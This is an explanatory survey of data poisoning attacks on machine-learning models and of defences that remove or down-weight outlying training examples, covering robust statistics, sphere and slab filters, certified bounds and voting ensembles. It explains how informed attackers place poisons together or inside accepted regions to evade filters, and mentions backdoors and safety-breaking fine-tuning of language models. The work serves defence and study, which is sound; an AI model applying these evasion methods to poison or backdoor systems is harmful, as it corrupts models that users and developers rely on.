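# Removing or reweighting training examples as a defence against outlier-based attacks

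## Poisoned data, outliers and pruning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning system learns. The added or altered examples are called poisons, and the rest are called clean. Developers often collect training data from sources they do not control, such as users' email, network traffic or the open web, so an attacker may not need to break into anything. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was built to pick up language from the people who talked to it, picked up offensive statements.

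One of the oldest defences assumes that poisoned examples look unusual. The defender measures how unusual each training example is, then removes the most unusual ones or gives them less weight during training.

### How a few examples move a model

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For each training example i a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

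(1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, include a term that penalises complicated models. They also note that the method assumes the training data come from the same source as the data the model will later be used on. An attacker with some control over the training data breaks that assumption.

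Averaging the loss over all examples gives little protection against a small minority of them. At the minimum, the slopes of all the losses cancel, so one example with a steep slope can balance many with gentle ones. For example, if a model is a single number θ, fitted to ten values with the squared loss (θ − xᵢ)², the best θ is the mean. If nine values are 10 and one is 100, the mean is 19. The nine ordinary values, each 9 away from the mean, together balance the one stray value, which is 81 away. If the stray value is 1,000, the mean rises to 109. With the absolute loss |θ − xᵢ|, the slope is equally steep at any distance, and the best θ is the median, which stays at 10.

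Real models have far more parameters, and a single poisoned example can shift many of them at once. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled mail which words suggest spam. Their "dictionary attack" put large numbers of ordinary words into messages that the victim would label as spam. With a poison rate (the poisons' share of the whole training set) of only about 1%, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that at a poison rate of 2% they held over six times as many words as the original mail, so a count of examples badly understated the attacker's share of the evidence.

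Kearns and Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues summarise, that an attacker who freely controls a share e/(1 + e) of the examples can in general keep a learner from reaching an error rate of e. For a target of 1% error, that share is just under 1%. This is a worst case over all learning problems, and particular attacks on particular models can need much less. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, says about 0.001% of the data is enough to induce failures in generative AI systems.

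### What the attacker is after

Cinà and colleagues distinguish three aims of poisoning attacks. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy overall. A spammer might use one to make a filter so unreliable that the user switches it off and reads the spam. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs. For example, a company might want a competitor's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoored filter might work normally except that it lets through any message containing a certain phrase. NIST (2025) makes the same division in its taxonomy but calls indiscriminate attacks "availability poisoning". For all three aims, the attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted.

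How easily a defender can detect poisoning depends on the attacker's aim. A general loss of accuracy will show up when the developer tests the model on held-out data. A targeted attack or a backdoor may barely change that test result, because the test set is unlikely to contain the chosen input or the trigger.

"Outlier-based attack" has two senses, and a defence has to do different things against each. An outlier is an example far from most others by some stated measure, such as distance, loss or gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters). In the more familiar sense, the attacker adds unusual points. Newsome and colleagues proposed such an attack against a virus detector in 2006. As Barreno and colleagues describe it, malicious training samples carry extra, irrelevant features, and the detector later blocks harmless traffic that has those features.

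In the other sense, the attacker exploits genuine data points that are unusual. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that further training on 100 harmless but atypical examples, picked from ordinary instruction data, severely weakens a language model's safety training. A search for tampering or harmful content would miss such examples, so a defence could detect them only by how unusual they are.

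### Weights, scores and thresholds

Deleting examples and turning them down are the same operation at different settings. Give each example a weight wᵢ and minimise the weighted loss:

w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Ordinary training gives every example the same weight. Pruning deletes some training examples, which is equivalent to setting every wᵢ to 0 or 1. Reweighting keeps an example but multiplies its loss by a chosen weight, often a fraction. In the ten-value example, giving the 100 a weight of 0.1 lowers the fitted number from 19 to about 11, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 10.

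To choose the weights, the defender gives each example a suspicion score, such as its distance from the centre of the data or its loss under a preliminary model. In pruning, wᵢ = 0 if the score is above a threshold and wᵢ = 1 otherwise.

A filter is judged by its recall (the share of poisons it removes) and its false positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes). Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. High recall therefore means little by itself, since a filter that removes every example has 100% recall.

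Because poisons are usually scarce, a filter with even a small false positive rate can remove more clean examples than poisons. Suppose a training set of 10,000 contains 100 poisons, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. It deletes 90 poisons and 297 clean examples. The poison rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but about three-quarters of the deleted examples are clean. Recall also doesn't measure whether the ten remaining poisons are enough for the attack to work.

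### The hope behind the defence

In the ten-value example, suppose the suspicion score is the distance from the median and the filter deletes any value that scores above 5. The 100 scores 90, so it is deleted and the mean returns to 10. An attacker who expects this can add 13 instead, which scores 3 and passes, but moves the mean only to 10.3. No single value that passes this filter can move the mean by more than 0.5, because it must lie within 5 of the median and has a weight of one tenth in the mean.

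Defences that filter outliers rest on the hope that any poisoned examples that evade the filter will do little harm. To get past the filter, an attacker has to make the examples less extreme, which should also weaken their effect.

A defender can easily lose this protection, even with ten numbers. Suppose the defender follows a common rule of thumb and deletes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. With nine values of 10 and one of 100, the mean is 19 and the standard deviation is 27, so the 100 is exactly three standard deviations away and the filter keeps it. The filter would also keep a value of 1,000 or a million. The defender computes the mean and standard deviation from the poisoned data, and a lone outlier among ten values increases the standard deviation in proportion to its distance from the mean.

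In larger models, filtering out outliers can fail in two further ways. Small shifts can add up when the attacker has many poisons that all push the model in the same direction. The filter's measure may also have little to do with the attacker's aim, since a poison can be close to its neighbours by distance and still change the answer on one chosen input. Whether filtering limits the damage is therefore an empirical question about a particular filter, model and attacker. It needs testing, above all against attackers who know which filter the defender uses and design their poisons to get past it, because such attackers have defeated several filters.

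The 100 might also be a true reading. A rare but legitimate example, such as one from a small group or an unusual situation, can score as high as a poisoned one, and deleting it does harm.

### From trimmed means to sanitised training data

Statisticians dealt with accidental outliers long before anyone worried about attackers. Faulty instruments and clerical errors produce bad readings, and a few of these can distort a mean. By the 1950s, statisticians had used trimmed means, on and off, for more than a century. A trimmed mean drops the k smallest and k largest of n values and averages the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, the trimmed mean in the ten-value example is 10 whether the stray value is 100 or 13.

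John Tukey explicitly proposed the trimmed mean for data with outliers in 1962, according to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025). The survey *Robust Estimation* compares it with the plain mean in a model of Tukey's, where some measurements come from a wider bell curve than the rest. It reports that when a tenth of the data are contaminated, the plain mean has an efficiency (roughly, how well it uses the data compared with the best method) of about 70%, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95%.

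For a single number, the hope behind the defence is in fact a theorem. Oliveira and colleagues let an adversary change up to a share ε of the sample in any way at all. If the clean data have standard deviation σ, and the statistician trims slightly more than εn values from each end, then with probability 1 − α the error is at most a constant times

σ√ε + σ√(log(4/α)/n)

The second term shrinks as data accumulate but the first does not, so more data at the same poison rate will not eliminate the attack's effect. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The trimming level depends on the poison rate ε, which a defender seldom knows, and later filters have the same problem. Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether the defender needs to know ε.

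Reweighting also has roots in robust statistics. In *Robust Statistics* (1989), the Analytical Methods Committee of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry recommended that chemists give outlying measurements less weight instead of rejecting them. Barreno and colleagues apply two of the field's measures for comparing procedures to security. The breakdown point is the fraction of the data an attacker must contaminate to move a result arbitrarily far. It is essentially zero for the mean and about one half for the median. The influence function measures how far contamination at a given point shifts the result.

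One early test of this idea on real data containing real attacks was in intrusion detection. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it learns to treat any attack in its training data as normal. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues added a cleaning stage before training, which most of the same group had already proposed in *Data Sanitization*. They split 300 hours of traffic into slices of about three hours and trained a small model on each. Every small model then voted on whether each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic was abnormal. A packet's suspicion score was the share of "abnormal" votes, and some runs gave more weight to models trained on more packets. They removed packets that scored above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest.

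When trained on uncleaned data, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attacks in the test traffic of three web hosts. After cleaning, it caught all of them, with false alarms on 0.10% to 0.34% of traffic. The detection rate of a second detector, Payl, rose to between 61% and 87%. These are large improvements, but they were measured on only 70 to 99 attack packets per host, and many of those came from a few attacks on the same forum software.

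The method depends on attacks being rare and brief, so that any one attack contaminates only a few slices. Cretu and colleagues stated this assumption and then deliberately violated it by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic awaiting cleaning. Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that separate sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, reasoning that few attackers could saturate all the sites at once. They also meant the filter to remove rare but harmless data, such as the random parts of web cookies.

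Distance and rarity are indirect signs of harm. Nelson and colleagues tried to measure harm directly in spam filtering. Their test, "reject on negative impact", trains a small filter with and without a candidate message and compares the two on mail with known labels. It excludes the message from the training set if the message makes the filter noticeably worse. In the first small trial, the test caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

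In the larger trial by Barreno and colleagues, recall on dictionary attacks was again 100%. Under the strongest of these attacks, at a poison rate of 1%, SpamBayes recognised only 4.6% of legitimate mail without filtering and 95% with it. But the false positive rate was now 2.8% for legitimate mail and 3.1% for ordinary spam, and training took about a hundred times as long.

The test did poorly against poisons aimed at one future message. Recall was 7% when the attacker could guess a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. An attacker with full knowledge still kept the filter from recognising the target as legitimate about four times in five. The known mail used for the comparison seldom resembled the target, so the comparison did not show the damage. Barreno and colleagues also worry that when a new type of spam appears and the user labels it correctly, the test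 may reject those messages too, because they look unlike the spam the filter has seen and more like some of its legitimate mail.

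## Removing points far from their class average

Barreno and colleagues' test measured how each message affected the spam filter, and it slowed training about a hundredfold. A defence that needs much less computation uses only the position of each example. It computes the average of each class and deletes the examples furthest from their own class average.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived an upper bound on the damage any attacker could do against such a filter. This bound, called a certificate, holds under two assumptions. Testing the filter against known attacks can't establish such a bound, because a future attacker may think of a better attack.

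In this setting, the attacker adds up to εn poisons to n clean examples, so the poison rate ε is a share of the clean examples. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method and wants to lower overall accuracy, but cannot alter existing examples. The defender deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total.

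### The sphere and slab rules

Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 or −1. Let a be the average of the examples that share its label, and b the average of the other class. The sphere rule keeps the example if it lies within a radius r of its own class average:

‖x − a‖ ≤ r

The slab rule looks only at the line that joins the two averages. It keeps the example if

|⟨x − a, a − b⟩| ≤ s

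The angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is the example's distance from a along the line, times the length of the line.

Suppose the positive class has its average at (10, 0) and the negative class has its average at (0, 0). Let r be 5 and s be 30, which allows a point to be up to 3 units from its class average along the line through the two averages. A positive example at (6, 0) is 4 units from its average, directly towards the negative class, so it passes the sphere rule but fails the slab rule. A positive example at (10, 40) is 40 units from its average, but at right angles to the line, so it fails the sphere rule and passes the slab rule.

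The sphere rule gets weaker as the number of features grows. If 784 features each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about √784 = 28 from its class average, because small deviations in many features add up. The radius has to be about that large, or the filter would delete most of the clean data. If the two class averages are only 10 apart, a poisoned example can lie on the average of the wrong class and still pass. The slab rule prevents this, but it doesn't limit how far a poisoned example can lie from its class average at right angles to the line between the two averages.

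### A bound that covers every attack

For a model with parameters θ, let C(θ) be its average loss on the clean examples, and let M(θ) be its largest possible loss on any single point that the filter would accept.

1. With enough clean data, the trained model's loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative. Adding the losses of the admitted poisons can only raise the total, so the clean total is at most the combined total.
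3. Training picks the parameters with the smallest combined total. Any other θ has a combined total at least as large.
4. At most εn poisons get in, and each adds at most M(θ). After division by n, the combined total for θ is at most C(θ) + ε · M(θ).

Together these give, for any θ,

worst-case loss ≲ C(θ) + ε · M(θ)

The defender can use whichever θ makes the right-hand side smallest. The formula no longer contains the attacker's whole set of poisoned points, so evaluating it only requires a search for the single worst point.

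Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), which is the loss used in the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. It is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for a point on the wrong side. The average hinge loss is therefore at least as large as the error rate, so an upper bound on the loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. For example, if a model has a clean loss of 0.02 and the worst point the filter admits has a loss of 0.2, then a poison rate of 30% gives 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the error is at most about 8%. If the filter admits a point with a loss of 10, a poison rate of only 3% adds 0.3 to the bound.

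The first assumption, in step 1, is that the model doesn't fit the training data much better than new data. Limiting the size of the weights keeps that gap small. The second, in step 3, is that deleting clean outliers barely changes the model. The filter removes some of these along with the poisoned points, so the real defender trains on fewer clean examples than the derivation allows for. This is a strong assumption. When Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the two rules, they set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each rule alone deletes 30% of the clean examples. If some of those are rare but important, the model may get worse even without an attacker, and the certificate would not reflect this.

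The calculation also needs the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues meant it for comparing defences at the design stage. The same procedure also generates a set of poisoned examples. Their measured effect is a lower limit on the worst case, so a defender can compare it with the upper bound to see how loose that bound could be.

### Results with the true averages

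The first experiments unrealistically gave the filter the true class averages, which poisoned points cannot shift. An attack that gets past this filter is a concern for ordinary defenders, who lack that advantage.

Two of the datasets contained images. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 784 pixels each. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which an existing image network had converted into 2,048 features each. Steinhardt and colleagues applied both rules and trained an SVM on the remaining data. When the poisoned points equalled 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the whole training set, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. The certified bounds on the error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

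The paper's own attack did the most damage. Two simpler attacks, one of which used copies of clean examples with the opposite label, did much less. A defender who had tested only those two would have overestimated the filter's strength.

The filter did badly on text. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, described by which of 89,527 distinct words they contain. Adding 750 poisoned reviews, or 3%, raised the error from 12% to 23%, although each one had to pass a filter that knew the true averages. The certificate was also much looser on text. Word features must be whole numbers, but the bound allowed fractions, so it covered poisoned examples that no real review could match. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the images were safe from this kind of attack, under their assumptions, and showed by example that the reviews were not. In 2018 the same three researchers published stronger attacks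 on defences of this type.

### When the poisons move the averages

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the data that need filtering. In the ten-value example, a single stray value inflated the standard deviation enough to pass a three-standard-deviation rule. Poisons can distort the slab rule in a similar way. A cluster of them pulls its class average to one side, which rotates both the line between the averages and the slab. Points far outside the original slab then pass.

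Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with averages computed from the poisoned data. At a poison rate of 30%, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With the true averages, the same two rules had held the error to 4%. At poison rates up to 5%, the attacker could not shift the averages enough to matter much, and the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

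The filter's statistics therefore need protection too. One way is to compute them from a small set of examples that the attacker cannot change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests this in a related setting, using a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and updates itself as it runs. The detector compares new points with a clean reserve. The simulated attacker knew the reserve and the detector's code, and moved outliers up to 90% of the way towards their nearest neighbours in the reserve. Across 360 runs at five attack strengths, the detector's false positive rate never rose. This protects clean examples from false alarms, but it does not necessarily mean that the detector catches outliers that closely resemble them.

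### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The same filter, with the same advantage, protected digits at a poison rate of 30% but failed on reviews at 3%. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in the datasets themselves. They ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

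They compared the datasets along the direction in which a model trained on clean data separates the classes. Separation is the distance between the two class averages in that direction, and spread is the standard deviation within a class. Room is the width of the region where the attacker may put points, such as the range of valid pixel values. The figures below are for SVMs.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase from poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
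|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email, spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

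Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to vulnerability. The Adult classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time and poison hardly affects it, while the cleaned-up Enron classifier is nearly perfect until the attack. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, and the 2017 bound suggests why. Well-separated, compact classes allow a model with a small clean loss C(θ), and a narrow admissible region limits the loss M(θ) of the worst admissible point. Suya and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for linear classifiers in general, with the model trained on clean data in place of θ. They also derive the optimal attack exactly for two bell-shaped classes in one dimension.

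The table shows that the filter had little damage to prevent at low poison rates on MNIST-1-7, where even an undefended classifier loses only 2.4 points at a rate of 3%. Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab rules to Enron, a harder test. The attack raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filter and from 2.9% to 34.8% without it, so the filter removed about a fifth of the damage. Deleting distant points greatly reduced the attacker's room, raising separation divided by room from 0.01 to 0.11. Separation divided by spread stayed at 1.18, since the filter cannot separate overlapping classes. Dogfish has a worse ratio of separation to room than the filtered Enron data but suffers far less damage, which suggests that on Enron the overlap matters more than the attacker's room.

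Better features can reduce the overlap. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from image networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage from poisoning fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. They describe this only as a correlation, but in a preliminary test on MNIST 1–7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also gradually changed the vulnerability.

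Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the failure on IMDB to its many irrelevant features. A word that appears at random in good and bad reviews gives the attacker another direction to move in, without moving the class averages apart. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, refined this explanation by arguing that the intrinsic dimension is what counts. This is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and it can be far smaller than the number of features. In synthetic data with 100 features, accuracy under attack dropped sharply for most defences as they made the underlying shape of the data more complex. Changing the number of features while keeping the shape equally complex had less effect.

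Ding and colleagues also tried a density-based filter, which groups points that have enough close neighbours and keeps only the largest group in each class. It generally picked out the poisons better than the sphere or slab rule. They proved that it can remove every poison if there is a large clean dataset and each poison lies at least some minimum distance outside the region the clean data occupy, but an informed attacker has no reason to keep that distance.

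Instead of using such rules, a defender could search for the set of points whose removal leaves the widest gap between the classes. Ding and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete even in a very simple case, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

### The limit for malicious noise

The first section gave Kearns and Li's result as the share of poison that rules out a target error. The result also implies that if an attacker controls a share r of the training set, no learner can guarantee an error below r/(1 − r) on every problem. For r = 3%, this bound is about 3.1%.

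Kearns and Li's proof in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* uses two possible true rules that disagree only on some rare inputs, which make up a share e of the clean data. The attacker controls a share r of the training set, so these inputs appear with correct labels at a rate of (1 − r)e. The attacker fills the share r with the same inputs, labelled as the other rule would label them. When r = (1 − r)e, the training set looks the same whichever rule is true. A learner can then do no better than guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of e = r/(1 − r). Deleting outliers doesn't help, because the learner can't tell from the data which of the rare examples are false.

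The expression r/(1 − r) is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, which Steinhardt and colleagues call ε. At their poison rate of 30%, the limit is therefore 30%, far above the 7% they certified for MNIST-1-7. The results are compatible because the limit is a worst case, and telling ones from sevens is easy. A particular learner can also do worse than the limit. On IMDB, a poison rate of 3% added 11 points of error.

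Theory also links how much poisoning an algorithm tolerates to how far apart the classes are. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* gives an efficient algorithm for learning linear rules that separate the classes by a gap, or margin, of γ. It can reach an error of e with malicious noise at a rate of up to about e · γ · √log(1/γ), compared with about e · γ for earlier efficient algorithms, and both limits fall as the margin narrows.

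Random labelling mistakes are much easier to handle than deliberate poisoning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that when each label is flipped by chance, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any accuracy short of perfection, provided the share of wrong labels stays clearly below one half. A few per cent of poison can do so much harm because the attacker chooses which points to corrupt and how.

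### Certificates since 2025

The 2017 certificate does not extend to neural networks. Step 3 of the derivation requires training to find the best parameters. Training does this for an SVM because the loss is convex, so any minimum is the lowest one. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one.

One response is to follow the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) belongs to a line of work that computes, at each training step, a range that must contain the parameters whatever the attacker does. These ranges can become too wide to prove anything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Solving it gives the true worst case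 for one fixed starting point and order of the data.

Sosnin and colleagues' formulation can describe a neural network, but all their experiments used a single linear layer, even smaller than the models of 2017, and between 80 and 320 training examples. With 100 examples and an hour of computing, they could prove the exact worst case for at most five flipped labels. The range-based methods certified an accuracy of 0% on the same datasets.

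Certificates for larger models mostly come from voting, which doesn't require finding the poisons. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. An added poison lands in one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by more than 2m votes, m poisons cannot overturn the result. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) calls this approach the state of the art for certified image classification. The classifiers can be any neural networks, but each is trained on only a fraction of the data, which tends to make it less accurate.

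*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact guarantees to neural networks and such voting ensembles, but only against attackers who flip labels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) bases its guarantees on differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can influence the model. It also covers backdoors, in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

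Rose and Oprea (2026) combine voting with noise in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They train 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added to the features. They tested the method on ones and sevens against a backdoor attacker who can slightly alter 2% of the training images and also the test image. The certified accuracy, meaning the share of test images that the vote provably classifies correctly despite any such attack, was over 45%. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could certify nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images could be altered. Rose and Oprea's guarantee is still weak, since a classifier that gave every image the same answer would score about 50% on this measure. For plain poisoning of the full ten-digit set, adding noise helped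 when the attacker could change each image only a little. When the attacker could change each image twice as much, the result was almost the same as for sampling alone.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also applies voting to language models. It certifies properties of generated text, including an AI agent's calls to outside tools when 0.5% of the training data are poisoned. Against practical backdoor attacks, splitting the data and combining the resulting models cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

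## Spam and review classifiers against an informed attacker

Few filters come with a useful certificate, so most of the evidence about them comes from testing them against attacks. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker takes the filter into account. Three 2018 studies showed this for small linear classifiers, with spam and film reviews among the main examples.

### Attackers who ignore the filter

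Earlier researchers had developed "optimal" attacks, in which the attacker searches for the poisoned training examples that raise a classifier's error the most. The search accounts for how the classifier learns, but not for any filtering before training. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple filter prevents most of the damage from these attacks.

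The defender has a set of trusted examples that the attacker cannot alter. One version of the filter scores each new example by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example of the same class. The defender sets a threshold that about 99% of the trusted examples would pass, and deletes any new example that scores above it.

The first test used 200 training emails from the public Spambase collection. Poisons equal to 20% of the clean examples raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the filter, the error was 11.4% at this and every other poison rate tested, including zero, which suggests that the filter removed every poison. On 800 images of ones and sevens from MNIST, the same poison rate raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1% without the filter and to 7.0% with it. Four other outlier detectors did nearly as well at the same threshold.

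In these tests, Paudice and colleagues gave the filter as many trusted examples as there were training examples, though they expect a real defender to check only a small fraction of the data by hand. A defender with that much trusted data could ignore the suspect data and train on the trusted examples alone.

The filter did worse against a cruder attack, which gives the wrong label to ordinary emails chosen at random. Without a filter, random mislabelling at a rate of 20% raised the spam error to 18.0%, slightly less than the optimised attack did, but with a filter the error was 14.9%, compared with about 12% for the optimised attack. The mislabelled emails were on average closer to genuine examples of the class they were assigned to, so fewer of them stood out as outliers.

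### Less conspicuous poisons

An attacker can also make optimised poisons less conspicuous. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how much this reduces the damage the poisons do. They attacked LASSO, a linear method that drops unhelpful features, using data on spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress.

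In a test that mixed two poisons from an existing attack that ignores detection with 40 genuine examples, three of the four outlier detectors gave the poisons the highest scores on all three datasets. After the attacker's goal was changed so that poisons far from genuine examples counted as failures, some genuine examples scored higher than the poisons in nearly all cases. A defender who deleted the highest scorers would then have deleted genuine data first.

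The less conspicuous poisons did less harm. In an artificial dataset with 50 clean examples, one unrestricted poison lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender deleted any point too far from its nearest neighbour, the most harmful poison that could pass this filter lowered accuracy only to about 94%. If the attacker overestimated the distance threshold, the filter deleted the poison and the attack had no effect.

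Defenders hope for this trade-off, and it held here even though the attacker knew the filter. But the attacker had only one poison, so the test could not show the combined effect of many. Frederickson and colleagues favour a strict threshold, although thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 gave almost the same accuracy. They also warn that a strict filter rejects genuine data when the data change over time.

### Five filters and a well-informed attacker

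In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the three researchers who had derived the 2017 certificate gave the attacker many poisons, and let the attacker plan them together. They tested five filters, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) describe in the journal version as covering the existing approaches:

- The distance filter is the sphere rule from the previous section.
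- The slab filter is the slab rule from the same section.
- The loss filter trains a preliminary model on all the data, poisons included, and scores each example by its loss under that model.
- The subspace filter assumes that clean examples vary mainly in a limited number of directions. It finds the fewest directions that reproduce the data with an error below 5%, and scores each example by the size of the part they leave out. If the only such direction is (1, 0), the example (3, 4) scores 4.
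- The neighbour filter scores an example by its distance to the fifth-nearest example in the training data.

Each filter deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and the defender trains a linear classifier on the rest. The defender has no trusted data, so every filter's estimate of what is normal is fitted to data that include the poisoned examples.

The attacker has the same aim and knowledge as in the 2017 work, but also knows the test data. The attacker can add poisoned examples numbering up to 3% of the clean examples.

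### Results at a poison rate of 3%

The five filters defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but they did much worse against the new attacks, whose poisoned examples could get past all of them.

The error rose from 3% to 23.7% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29.2% on the IMDB film reviews. The 2017 attack had reached 23% on IMDB at the same poison rate, but Koh and colleagues note that it could not evade a filter based on loss. The new attacks could, and their poisoned examples contained each word a whole number of times, as real messages do, so the damage did not depend on impossible documents.

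The error rose less on the two image datasets. It went from 1% to about 8% on the photographs of dogs and fish, and barely changed on MNIST-1-7.

Filtering explains only part of the better results, since MNIST-1-7 is hard to poison even without a filter. A rough comparison with the undefended classifiers that Suya and colleagues attacked at the same poison rate suggests that filtering prevented about a third of the damage on Enron and very little on the dog-fish dataset.

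Koh and colleagues also found that the distance filter was essential, while the neighbour and subspace filters added little. This is partly because, with the hinge loss, a poison that the model has not yet fitted pulls on the weights in proportion to the size of its features. Without a limit on distance, the attacker could make a single poison as powerful as needed.

### Why poisons placed together look normal

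A one-dimensional example shows the weakness of the neighbour filter. Suppose 200 clean values lie between 0 and 10, and the attacker adds one poison at 100. Its fifth-nearest neighbour is at least 90 away, so it gets by far the highest score. If the attacker adds six poisons at 100, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. All six get the lowest possible score, although they are as far from the clean data as the single poison was.

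Grouping can weaken the subspace filter in a similar way. A lone poison in an unusual direction has little effect on which directions the filter treats as normal. If many poisons share that direction, it accounts for a noticeable part of the variation in the data, and the filter is more likely to treat it as normal. The filter can then reproduce more of each poison, which lowers the poison's score.

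The loss filter depends on its preliminary model fitting the poisons badly, but that model is trained on the poisons too. Fitting one poison in a tight group fits the others as well, which reduces the total loss more than fitting an isolated point. Training is therefore more likely to move the model towards a group. If it does, the poisons have low losses, and the clean examples that the model now gets wrong have high ones. Deleting the examples with the highest losses can then remove clean data that would have helped to correct the model.

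All three filters fail for much the same reason as the three-standard-deviation rule in the first section. When a filter estimates what is normal from the whole training set, including the attacker's examples, the attacker has some control over that estimate.

The distance and slab filters are harder to manipulate in this way, because poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data barely move a class average. The attacker instead looks for harmful points inside the region these filters accept, which is large when there are thousands of word features.

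Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the poisons need not weaken an attack. Suppose the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Against a two-class SVM, an attacker who uses many copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, can then produce any model that a scattered attack could. Roughly, this works because the pulls of unfitted poisons on the model add up, so several copies of their average pull just as hard as the original points. The average is also accepted, because the region is convex. The same result holds for logistic regression, another common linear classifier.

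Outlier detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as random measurement noise, because unrelated errors seldom land in the same place. An attacker chooses all the poisoned examples together, so they can be unusual without being isolated. Adding more filters of the same kind does not solve this, because they also assume that unusual examples are isolated.

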